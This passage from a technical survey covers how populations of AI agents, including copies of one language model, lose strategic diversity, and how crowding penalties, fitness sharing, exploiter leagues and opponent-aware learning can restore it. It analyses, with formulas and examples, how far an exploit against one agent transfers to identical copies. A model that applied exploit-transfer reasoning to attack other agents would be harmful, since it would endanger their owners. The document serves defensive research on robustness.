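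Agents that each learn from their own experience would soon differ slightly by chance, and the equations would amplify the difference. Copies of a commercial model usually can't diverge this way, because the provider trains one set of weights for all customers. Rewarding rare choices would not make identical copies differ either, which may be why the learning rule in *The Clone Game* combines such a reward with a private niche for each agent.

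The trap matters less in a large population. Two players who each flip a coin choose alike half the time, but fifty coin-flippers on Ezaki's roads lose only 0.8 minutes compared with a perfect split. Random choice by identical agents would be enough to keep a thousand agents from crowding into one option, but the language models in these experiments often did much worse than random choice.

### Giving copies a way to differ

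Even when a penalty for crowding is large, visible and well understood, copies of one model may all stay with the same choice or all switch at once. They can spread out only if something makes them behave differently from one another.

Random numbers can lead agents to choose differently if each agent gets its own. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that a shared random number does not separate agents, because they all see the same value. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained agents to choose opposite actions. Each agent drew a random number and showed it to the other, and the ranking of the numbers determined which agent took which action. These agents succeeded every time, while agents without random numbers succeeded about half the time.

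Labels can replace random numbers, but only if agents have a way to turn them into different choices. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a Qwen model to collect eight objects in ten steps without both reaching for the same one. If two copies choose independently from the same probabilities over K objects, they collide at least 1/K of the time at any sampling temperature, or one time in eight with eight objects. Naming one copy Leader and the other Follower was not enough, because the names did not determine which objects each should take. In the main comparison, pairs that used a standard reasoning method succeeded in 40.7 percent of trials, and pairs that tried to predict each other's choices succeeded in 72.7 percent. Pairs instructed to work out a division of the objects from the scene and take the share that matched their own label succeeded in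 99.3 percent.

Stronger models may find such a division without special instructions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told models that they were playing copies of themselves. In two-player games that reward different choices, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger model may have used those labels to decide which copy took which option.

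An enforcer could also vary what each agent sees. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to 5 of 20 agents and only the previous day's travel times to the rest, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everybody did. The warned agents avoided the emptier road and the others tended to take it, so the two groups partly balanced each other. When options are equally attractive, listing them in different orders for different agents might also spread out their choices. In one version of Foster's game, the three commercial models each chose whichever action came first in at least 348 of 360 replies.

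Agents can make different choices while all following the same strategy. If a thousand agents acting for buyers run on the same model and each picks one of ten opening offers at random, they all follow the same rule and share its weaknesses. A penalty based on how often each offer appears would not change this, because the ten offers are already about equally common.

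## Learning algorithms that make crowding costly

Copies of one language model can all make the same choice even when they are shown a penalty for crowding. Designers can instead build the penalty into the procedure that selects or trains agents, so that common behaviour is rewarded less during learning and no agent has to predict what the others will do.

### Fitness sharing

Genetic algorithms have worked this way since the 1980s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and copies the better ones with random changes. Without a check, near-copies of one good solution often fill the population. In 1987, Goldberg and Richardson proposed fitness sharing, which divides each solution's score by the number of similar solutions. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) gives the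 usual formula:

F′ᵢ = Fᵢ / (sh(dᵢ₁) + sh(dᵢ₂) + …)

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d ≤ σ, and 0 otherwise

Here Fᵢ is the score of solution i, and dᵢⱼ is its distance from solution j. Solutions share only within the radius σ, and α sets how quickly sharing fades with distance. With σ = 10 and α = 1, the solution itself adds 1 to the divisor, a neighbour at distance 4 adds 0.6, and one at distance 12 adds 0. If those are its only neighbours, a score of 1.0 falls to 1.0/1.6 = 0.625.

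In the earlier example, strategy A is worth 1.0 and strategy B is worth 0.8. If they are further apart than σ and 80 of 90 agents use A, each of the 80 gets 1.0/80 = 0.0125, while each of the other ten, using B, gets 0.8/10 = 0.08. B spreads until 50 agents use A and 40 use B, when every agent gets 0.02.

Unlike the subtracted penalty in the earlier example, division has no threshold of strength below which B disappears. Every strategy with a positive score keeps a share proportional to that score, so even one worth 0.1 would hold an eleventh of the population against A. But ten different strategies worth 0.1 each would together hold half the population and lower the average payoff to 0.55.

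A threshold returns if the strategies are similar enough to share with each other. Suppose each user of A counts as a fraction s of a copy of B. When nearly everyone uses A, a rare B grows only if 0.8/s is greater than 1.0, so s must be below 0.8. With σ = 10 and α = 1, B must be more than 2 units from A. A wide radius therefore leaves B unprotected, while a narrow one lets A's users split into slightly different versions that no longer share.

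The survey *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015) says the sharing function needs careful adjustment because it ties scores to distances, which are otherwise unrelated. One later version finds the clusters automatically but still needs a preset radius and assumes that good solutions lie at least two radii apart, according to *An Evolutionary Algorithm with Advanced Goal and Priority Specification for Multi-objective Optimization* (2011).

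### Rare solutions in language-model training

In much of the reinforcement learning that teaches language models to reason, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. *F-GRPO* (2026) explains how this can eliminate correct but unusual solutions. An approach that the model uses 2 percent of the time is missing from about 85 percent of groups of eight attempts. When an approach is missing, training cannot reinforce it, and it loses probability to the common approaches.

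Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, apply what amounts to fitness sharing. A larger language model sorts the attempts at each problem by their general method, ignoring differences in wording or algebra. Each attempt then contributes to training with the weight

(1/f^α) × (r − μ)/s

where r is the attempt's reward, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, f is the number of attempts that used the same method, and α sets the strength of the correction.

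Suppose five of eight attempts succeed by factoring an equation, one succeeds by drawing a graph and two fail. Without the correction, each success has a weight of 0.58, so factoring gets five times as much total reinforcement as graphing. At α = 1, each factoring success has a weight of 0.12 and the graphing success keeps its 0.58, so the two methods get equal total reinforcement. But the formula also divides the penalties for failed attempts, so it penalizes a failure by a common method less than a failure by a rare one. This could discourage rare methods that work only some of the time.

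Hu and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over values of k up to 64. On problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.160 with the correction. Gains on other models were smaller. On a set of very hard mathematics questions, the correction raised OLMo-3-7B's score only from 0.155 to 0.159. In a hand-checked comparison on 20 competition problems, Qwen trained with the correction found more of the methods people use than the untrained model did on four problems, and the same number on the other sixteen. The comparison did not include a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much the correction contributed.

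The correction makes one model's attempts more varied, but agents that all run on that model still share its weaknesses. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a population of separate policies, meaning rules that map situations to actions. They start from an objective that adds up the policies' quality and subtracts a penalty for each pair that behaves alike:

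S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−dᵢⱼ²/ℓ²)

The second sum is over all pairs of policies. Here fᵢ is the quality of policy i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the behaviour of policies i and j, and ℓ sets the distance over which the penalty acts.

This objective can reward a policy for getting worse. Four identical policies of quality 1 score 4 − 6 = −2, because they form six pairs and each pair subtracts 1. If one of them became useless, the score would rise to 3 − 3 = 0. When Hedayatian and colleagues trained with the exact penalty, some policies degenerated and could not easily recover. They therefore kept the reward for quality at full strength and used the penalty only to push policies' behaviour apart. With this change, policies that learned Atari games from the screen matched the quality of those from standard training and were much more diverse.

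The push is proportional to the difference between two policies, so it is zero if they behave exactly alike. Identical learners would stay identical, as in the symmetry trap that Karuturi and colleagues describe.

### Malthusian reinforcement learning

These methods use a formula to set the penalty for crowding. The penalty can also come from the environment, if successful agents multiply until they get in each other's way. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on this idea in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that rising incomes lead to population growth.

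The algorithm runs many copies of a game, called islands. The players belong to one or more species, and all members of a species share one neural network. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Each species assigns its members to islands at random, using its own set of probabilities.
2. The members play one episode, and their experience on all islands trains the species' network.
3. The algorithm averages the rewards that each species earned on each island.
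4. Each species raises the probability of the islands where it earned most, so more of its members play there next time.

A strategy that works for five players may fail for thirty, so as their number grows, players have to find better strategies to keep earning the same reward. Another term in step 4 keeps a few members on poorer islands. To limit computation, the total number of players is fixed, at 960 in the experiments, and split equally among the species. A species can therefore abandon an island but can never die out, so these experiments do not test whether crowding stops one species from replacing the others.

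The game Clamity tests whether crowding makes agents explore. Players start as swimming larvae in the middle of a map and can settle at any moment. A settled clam grows a shell and earns food in proportion to its size, but earns nothing if its shell touches another's. Richer feeding spots lie more than ten steps away. A lone learner earns less for every step it delays settling, so it learns to settle at once and never finds the richer spots. In a crowd, players who settle at once block each other, which gives them a reason to swim outwards.

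Leibo and colleagues tested the players alone on an island. Species trained with changing population sizes consistently swam to the rich spots. Agents trained alone did not, even with an added curiosity reward, a strong standard method. Players trained in fixed groups of 32 also found the spots, but less reliably, and later stopped going to them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from crowding during training, and population growth seems to make it more reliable.

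The second game, Allelopathy, tested specialisation. Two types of shrub suppress each other's growth. A player earns more for each consecutive shrub of the same type, up to a reward of 250, and drops back to 1 after switching. Specialists in one shrub also help specialists in the other by clearing away the competing shrub. Leibo and colleagues compared a single species of 960 players with four species of 240 each, on 60 islands. The four species earned more, both in total and per player. They also did better in a version where one shrub was much more common but worth at most 8.

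This result depends on two features that a market of AI agents may lack. The game rewards a mixture of specialists, and the separate networks let each species learn a different role. A single shared network would have to learn both roles and a way to decide which player takes each one. The comparison between one species and four mainly shows the value of separate networks, since both populations could grow and become crowded.

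*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a world that starts with one agent and where any agent can reproduce at any time. Because no type has a fixed quota, researchers could use such a world to test whether one type takes over.

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) studies competition without population growth. Learners predict prices, weather, traffic and similar series under changing conditions, such as rising, falling or flat markets. Only the best predictor in each round learns from that round. Li measures specialisation on a scale from 0, for a learner with no preference among conditions, to 1, for a learner that specialises fully in one. The average across six data sets was 0.75 when learners received a bonus in their favoured conditions. Without the bonus it stayed above 0.30, compared with about 0.13 for a random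 baseline.

Li concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. However, only one learner can win each round, so k learners devoted to conditions worth V can each expect V/k, which is the fitness-sharing formula again. Li also proves that useful specialisation disappears when only one set of conditions occurs, because there is nothing else to specialise in. If every buyer bargained with the same kind of supplier over the same kind of part, this mechanism could not keep several bargaining strategies in use. Another weakness is that the scale would give a high score to a population in which every learner specialised in the same conditions.

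### Collision and exploits in the Clone Game

The most direct test of a crowding cost as protection against exploits is *The Clone Game*. Its measure of uniformity is strategic collision. In a simple version, this is the probability that two agents choose the same action. If agent i chooses action a with probability pᵢ(a), the collision rate for agents i and j is

pᵢ(a)pⱼ(a) + pᵢ(b)pⱼ(b) + …

Suppose each exploit works against exactly one action. An attacker watches agent i, builds an exploit against the action it takes, and tries it on agent j. The attempt succeeds only if agent j takes the same action, so the probability that an exploit transfers equals the collision rate. If every agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, that rate is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. An attacker who knows these probabilities can succeed 70 percent of the time by always targeting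 the most common action.

Standard learning rules don't account for this risk. They are usually designed for low regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned from the best single action in hindsight. Suppose a thousand agents all choose A, which earns 1.0, over B, which earns 0.8. No agent has any regret, since none could gain by switching, and total welfare is as high as possible. But the collision rate is 1, and one exploit works on every agent. Regret does not reflect this because the payoffs leave out the exploit. Even if they included it, an agent that joined the crowd would bear only a small part of the risk it added, since joining makes the exploit more valuable against everyone who uses A.

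#### Ecological Mirror Descent

The comparison rule in *The Clone Game* is Hedge, which chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After each round, Hedge multiplies each action's weight by exp(ηu), where u is what the action earned or would have earned and η is the learning speed. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) notes that Hedge's total regret over T rounds with K actions grows only as √(T log K), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For small η, Hedge behaves like the replicator equation, so A takes over as before.

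Ecological Mirror Descent, or Eco-MD, adds a bonus for actions that are rare in the population and an "anonymous private niche", which presumably gives each agent a favoured action of its own. One rule that fits this description is

new weight of a = old weight × exp(η[u(a) + λ(1 − x(a)) + νnᵢ(a)])

where x(a) is the share of the population choosing a, and nᵢ(a) is 1 if a belongs to agent i's niche and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ and ν set the strength of the bonus and of the niche, which separates agents that start out identical.

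Without the niche, a bonus of λ(1 − x) has the same effect as a penalty of λx, because adding the same amount to every action's payoff doesn't change the differences between them. The shares of A and B therefore settle at the values they reached under the earlier penalty, with λ replacing k, and these shares determine the collision rate.

| Strength of the rarity bonus λ | A's share | Collision rate | Success of an attack on A | Average payoff lost |
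|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.52 | 60% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.58 | 70% | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.82 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

#### Results in six games

*The Clone Game* compares the two rules in six matrix games, in which a fixed table gives the payoff for every combination of actions. On average, Eco-MD reduced attack success from 0.613 to 0.472 and the collision rate from 0.569 to 0.430, and kept 94 percent of Hedge's welfare. The bonus made the populations more varied, moving them from the equivalent of an even choice among about 1.8 actions to one among about 2.3, but nearly half of attacks still worked.

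Whether this is worth a 6 percent loss of welfare depends on how much an agent loses in a successful attack. If the welfare figure excludes losses from attacks and an attacker strikes every round, Eco-MD's protection outweighs the lost welfare when a successful attack takes more than 0.06/0.141, or about 43 percent, of what an agent earns per round under Hedge. If the attacker strikes one round in ten, a successful attack has to take more than four rounds' earnings.

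Fixed games leave several problems untested. The list of actions is set in advance, so agents cannot disguise a popular action as several different ones. Each exploit works against only one action, whereas an exploit against a shared language model could work on its copies regardless of the actions they chose. A fixed payoff table also cannot represent an attacker who keeps learning. *The Clone Game* includes one test in which conditions change partway through, and Eco-MD left agents less exposed to probing after the change.

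Owners may also not want to use Eco-MD, because the rarity bonus exists only inside the learning rule and nobody pays it to them. At λ = 0.5 in the example, users of Eco-MD earn 0.94 on average, while an owner who switches to Hedge soon earns 1.0. If owners copy whoever earns most, Hedge spreads and the protection disappears. Attacks could reverse this if they fell mainly on users of the most common action and reduced their earnings enough. Otherwise, an enforcer would have to pay the bonus in real money.

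#### What happens as the bonus fades

*The Clone Game* proves that Eco-MD keeps the no-regret guarantee, apart from an explicit additional term, if the ecological pressure λ decays over time. A term of this kind arises because the bonus distorts each round's payoffs by at most about λ. If λ falls as 2/√t in round t, the total distortion over T rounds grows only as √T, so the average per round goes to zero.

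The same decay can remove the diversity. With λ = 2/√t, the bonus falls below the threshold of 0.2 after round 100, and A begins to take over again. In this example, any schedule that drives average regret to zero also drives B's average share to zero, because average regret per round is 0.2 times that share. A permanent bonus keeps B in use, but regret then stays above zero, at 0.06 per round when λ = 0.5.

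A fading bonus could have lasting benefits where several actions are equally good, since agents that have spread out have no reason to move back together. It could also help if exploits are a danger mainly in early rounds. When one action is strictly better, a population cannot both eliminate regret and stay diverse unless the payoffs include the losses from attacks.

### Fixing the amount of diversity directly

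How much diversity a rarity bonus produces depends on the payoffs, so a designer who wants a certain level has to find the right bonus strength by trial and error. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) presents a method called Diversity Control (DiCo) that sets the level directly. DiCo leaves rewards unchanged and builds the diversity into the agents' networks.

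Each agent's action in a given situation is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own:

action of agent i = shared part + (D/D̂) × own part

D is the chosen diversity, meaning the average distance between two agents' actions over all pairs and many situations. D̂ is the same average for the agents' own parts before rescaling. Suppose two robots push with a shared force of 2, and their own parts are +0.5 and −0.5, so D̂ is 1. If D is 3, DiCo multiplies the own parts by 3, giving total forces of 3.5 and 0.5. Training can change the shared force and the own parts, but the average distance stays at 3.

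Bettini and colleagues tested DiCo on simulated robots, with three to five training runs per setting. In a task where four robots start together and collect four pieces of food, identical robots moved as a group and ate one piece at a time. Unconstrained robots learned to spread out, though two of them sometimes chased the same piece. With D set to 6, the robots learned the best division faster. In a game of tag, two unconstrained chasers both ran straight at their target and reached a diversity of only 0.3. Setting D to 0.6 nearly doubled their reward, because the chasers learned to cut off the target's escape. So unconstrained training can settle on low diversity even when higher diversity would earn more reward.

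Less diversity is sometimes better. In another task, Bettini and colleagues improved training by setting D below the level that unconstrained robots reached. They consider the method's main limitation to be that users must know a suitable value of D in advance. They suggest searching for one over repeated training runs, or setting only a minimum or a maximum.

The average distance between agents can also fail to reveal that most of them behave identically. If three of four agents are identical and the fourth differs from them by 12, three of the six pairs are 12 apart and three are 0 apart, so the average is 6. DiCo would accept this, although an exploit against the common behaviour would work on three quarters of the agents. Fitness sharing would penalise the group of three for its size.

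DiCo also requires one designer to control every agent's network during training. That is realistic for a team of robots or one company's agents, but in a market where agents have independent owners, an enforcer can usually change only what each strategy earns.

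## Training agents to beat the current leader

An exploiter is an agent trained to beat particular opponents rather than to play well in general. Like a predator, it can adapt to its targets, whereas a penalty set by a formula stays the same however agents respond to it. If people build exploiters mainly against whichever strategy is most common, that strategy's users lose more as it spreads, and nobody has to measure how common each strategy is or choose the strength of a penalty. But the leader can also learn, and the attacks may make it stronger.

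### Cycles in which every strategy has a counter

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Let r, p and s be the shares of a population that always play rock, paper and scissors, respectively. Against a random opponent from this population, rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r.

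In rock-paper-scissors, rock's payoff does not depend on rock's own share, so the check on rock acts with a delay. At 60 percent rock and 20 percent each of paper and scissors, rock earns 0, paper earns 0.4 and scissors earns −0.4. Paper spreads, and rock's payoff turns negative once paper is more common than scissors. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares stays constant, so no strategy disappears and the shares cycle forever. In a finite population, chance can still eliminate one strategy and end the cycle. If paper dies out, for example, rock takes over because it beats scissors.

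Cycles are also a problem for self-play, which trains an agent against its own latest version. An agent that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one, but the agent makes no progress. In a blog post quoted by Inverse, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind describe such an agent as "chasing its tail". Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against a mixture of all earlier versions. Once that mixture is equal parts rock, paper and scissors, no choice beats it on average.

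Some games have no cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent v has a rating f(v), and the result against an agent w is the difference:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Exploiters can hold back a leader for long only if the game has a substantial cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents cancel out its losses against others.

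### AlphaStar's league

In the computer game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Many strategies beat one approach and lose to another. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepMind trained an agent called AlphaStar in a league of twelve learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. The learners had three roles:

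- Three main agents, one for each of the game's "races", try to beat everyone. They play 35 percent of their games against the current main agents, 50 percent against all past players, and the rest against past main exploiters and old main agents that they can no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters play only against main agents. When one beats all three current main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or reaches a time limit, the league saves a frozen copy and resets the exploiter to its starting point.
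- Six league exploiters search for strategies that no player in the league can beat. After saving a copy of one, the league resets it with a probability of 25 percent.

In games against past players, a main agent usually meets opponent B with a probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the agent's win rate against B and p controls how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. For example, if a league has 100 past players, the main agent might win 90 percent of its games against each of 99 of them but only 20 percent against the last, a specialised counter-strategy. If the league chose opponents evenly, the agent would face the counter-strategy in 1 percent of these games. With p = 2, it would do so in 0.64/(0.64 + 99 × 0.01), or about 39 percent. A rare counter-strategy can therefore put pressure on the main agent while it is still rare, whereas paper must first spread through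 a population of rock players.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of exploiters in a simplified setting with one map and one race. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale, where a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. They also measured how well each league did against other leagues when both sides used their best mixture of players.

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Performance of the whole league |
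|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

A separate comparison without exploiters measured how much agents forget. Agents trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, but they won an average of 46 percent of games against their hardest past version. Fictitious self-play raised that win rate to 69 percent but lowered the rating to 1,143. An even mix of self-play and games against difficult past players produced a rating of 1,540 and a win rate of 71 percent.

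Some of the league's variety came from human games. Every agent started by imitating them, and training penalized agents for moving too far from human play. Without human data, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Repeatedly resetting exploiters to the imitation stage resupplied variety from human play, much as mutation resupplies lost strains of bacteria.

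Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 players, but the main agents did not keep using a range of equally good strategies. New main agents consistently beat older ones. One player was part of the league's strongest mixture for five days, until newer players beat it completely. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The exploiters' variety also depended on the league's rules, because a frozen copy stays in the league even if it loses every game.

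A smaller league may not maintain even that variety. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league of one main agent and four exploiters, which generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. The agents kept improving, but within five days of training their strategies varied very little.

### Measuring diversity by who beats whom

A count of players would make AlphaStar's league look more diverse than it was, since many of the 900 could not compete with the latest main agents. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure called effective diversity, which counts only differences that help good agents beat each other:

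d = Σ pᵢpⱼ max(φᵢⱼ, 0)

The sum covers all pairs of agents, and φᵢⱼ is agent i's payoff against agent j. The weights pᵢ come from a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of agents that no agent in the population can beat on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, each weight is 1/3. The three winning pairs each contribute 1/3 × 1/3 × 1, so d = 1/3. The table below shows how diversity changes if the payoff for paper beating rock shrinks while the other two wins still earn 1.

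| What paper wins against rock | Weight of rock | Weight of paper | Weight of scissors | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 48% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.1 (rock beats paper) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Once rock beats both paper and scissors, it takes all the weight. Rock can only tie with itself, so diversity is zero no matter how many weaker strategies remain.

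Splitting a strategy among identical agents cannot raise this measure. If scissors appears as two identical agents, they share a weight of 1/3, and d stays at 1/3. But the measure doesn't depend on how many agents use each strategy. A population with 98 rock players, one paper player and one scissors player also scores 1/3, although an exploit against rock would work on 98 percent of it.

#### Rectified Nash

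Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a training method, the rectified Nash response, which aims to increase effective diversity. Each agent with a positive weight trains against the agents it already beats or ties, in proportion to those opponents' weights. In rock-paper-scissors, rock trains against scissors, paper against rock, and scissors against paper, and each learns to beat its opponent more decisively. If rock trained against paper instead, it would become more like scissors, and the three would grow more similar.

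Rectified Nash was tested on two highly cyclic games: Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and a related game about placing servers near customers. With equal training budgets, it produced stronger populations than self-play or two methods that train against mixtures of all earlier agents. If one agent beats all the others, that agent gets all the weight, and the method reduces to training against it.

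The method can also preserve diversity by overlooking a better strategy. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, that earns 0.4 against each of the others. If training starts with rock, it finds paper and scissors and then stops without finding X. Rock, for instance, trains only against scissors, where it already earns 1, so switching to X would lower its payoff to 0.4. Yet against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, X earns 0.4 and the others earn 0. Adding X to the population would cut effective diversity from 1/3 to zero.

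Rectified Nash worked poorly in StarCraft. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) trained populations of four agents, varying who played whom from one population to the next. They measured a population's diversity by comparing how often its two most similar agents built each type of unit.

| Whom each agent trains against | Best agent's average win rate | Unit types the population used | Diversity |
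|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| The next agent in a ring | 30% | 74% | 12% |
| Rectified Nash | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Itself | 44% | 53% | 0% |

Garnelo and colleagues report that rectified Nash collapsed onto a single agent and could not recover. The training schemes ranked differently in their simpler games, where training against everyone tended to make agents alike, while training in rings encouraged them to specialise. Results from small matrix games may therefore be a poor guide to which scheme would keep AI agents diverse in a real market.

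Diversity also had little relation to strength in the StarCraft comparison, where agents that trained only against themselves won almost as often as agents that trained against everyone. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that larger populations behaved more diversely, but training with diverse partners improved performance in only some of four games.

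### When nothing beats the leader

In a purely transitive game, exploiters cannot keep several strategies in use. If strategy A has a rating of 1.0 and B has 0.8, A wins 0.2 against B and ties against itself. An exploiter needs a higher rating than A to beat it, so it also beats B and becomes the new leader. Effective diversity is zero whether the old leader remains or a new one replaces it.

The choice of training opponent also makes little difference. Garnelo and colleagues prove that in such games, a small change that improves an agent against one opponent never makes it worse against another, so agents have no reason to specialise.

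The virus in the steady-state model of bacteria always gains when its host becomes common, because the model assumes that the virus can infect that host. An exploiter, however, has to find a weakness. If the most popular bargaining agent has no weakness that its competitors lack, its popularity raises the reward for finding an exploit, but attackers won't find one specific to that agent. In AlphaStar's league, the main exploiters performed worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that the main agents had become more robust.

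The exploiters may also have missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue particular goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which had no such goals. An attack may therefore fail because the attacker is weak, not because the target is robust, so a regulator should not treat a few failed attacks as proof that a dominant agent is safe.

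### Learners that anticipate their opponents

Even in a game with a cycle, agents may learn to stop cycling between strategies. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated 200,000 agents playing rock-paper-scissors. At each step, every agent played a random opponent and then adjusted its probabilities of choosing each move.

One population consisted of naive learners, which treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed. The other used a method called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which predicts the opponent's next adjustment. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how the two agents play, and v₁ the first agent's expected payoff. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase

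v₁(θ₁, θ₂)

and a LOLA learner changes it to increase

v₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the adjustment that a naive opponent would make next.

The naive learners split into three groups of about equal size: one almost always played rock, one paper and one scissors. A few agents kept switching to the strategy that beat the largest group, so the lead rotated. The LOLA learners all quickly settled on choosing each option with a probability of one third, so they count as one strategy.

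Yet both populations play the same overall mix, and in both, two agents picked at random make the same choice about a third of the time. The difference matters to an attacker who can study one agent. An attacker who identifies a rock player can win nearly every round with paper, but gains nothing on average against an agent that chooses evenly at random. The population that lost its strategic diversity was therefore harder to exploit in this game.

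The naive learners' diversity also depended partly on how the simulation represents their choices. When an agent plays one option nearly all the time, its updates become very small, so it tends to get stuck there. Bouteiller and colleagues attribute the three groups to this effect. Anticipation did not remove diversity in every game. In Hawk-Dove, naive and LOLA populations both split into mostly aggressive and mostly yielding agents.

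### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs to defeat all earlier winners. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must constantly adapt just to keep up with their competitors.

The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Each battle takes place in a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. Warriors take turns executing one instruction and can overwrite any cell, including each other's code. The goal is to make opponents crash by getting them to execute an invalid instruction. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

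A battle of N warriors lasts up to T steps, and the survivors at each step share N/T points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, both score 0.5 for the first half and the survivor scores 1 for the second, so the final scores are 1.5 and 0.5.

Each run began with one human-written warrior. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modified programs to find one that scored well in a battle with the past champions. The best program became the new champion and joined the opponents for the next round. Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 starting warriors and varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face.

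Within each round, a method called MAP-Elites kept the search varied. It sorts programs into a grid by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best program in each cell, so a program competes only with others that behave similarly. Like a rarity bonus, this protects unusual programs from a common one that scores higher. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found weaker programs, so the opponents alone did not supply the diversity it needed.

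#### Similar behaviour from different code

In a preliminary experiment, the model evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-designed ones. Of the human warriors, 96.3 percent lost to or tied with at least one of these specialists, but the average specialist defeated or tied only 27.9 percent of them.

Training against a growing series of champions produced generalists instead. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-designed warriors and found that later champions defeated or tied more of them. One of the best champions defeated about 80 percent of the human-designed warriors and tied another 4 percent.

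Champions from separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues measured by the champions' scores against each human warrior. The champions' code did not converge, since the variation between runs stayed about the same from round to round when a language model was used to represent each program's text as a list of numbers.

The convergence in behaviour was weak and visible only when many runs were combined. The fitted trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the convergence may also reflect success, because two warriors that beat almost every opponent have similar scores even if they win in different ways.

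Training against more past champions also reduced cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three champions, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. Warriors trained against up to ten past champions formed 77 percent fewer of these cycles than warriors trained against only the latest one. Exploiters rely on cycles to keep several strategies in use, so training agents against old opponents weakens this kind of check.

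The experiment does not directly test whether strategies can coexist, because each run produces a single line of champions, earlier warriors never change, and none can die out. The result still matters for AI agents from different suppliers. Two bargaining agents with different code might not share a software bug, but if competition has taught them to bargain the same way, one negotiating trick could work against both. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that self-play searches for the most robust solutions, not for every way to beat a given opponent. A designer who wants varied strategies has to make variety a separate goal.

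### Language models that attack and defend

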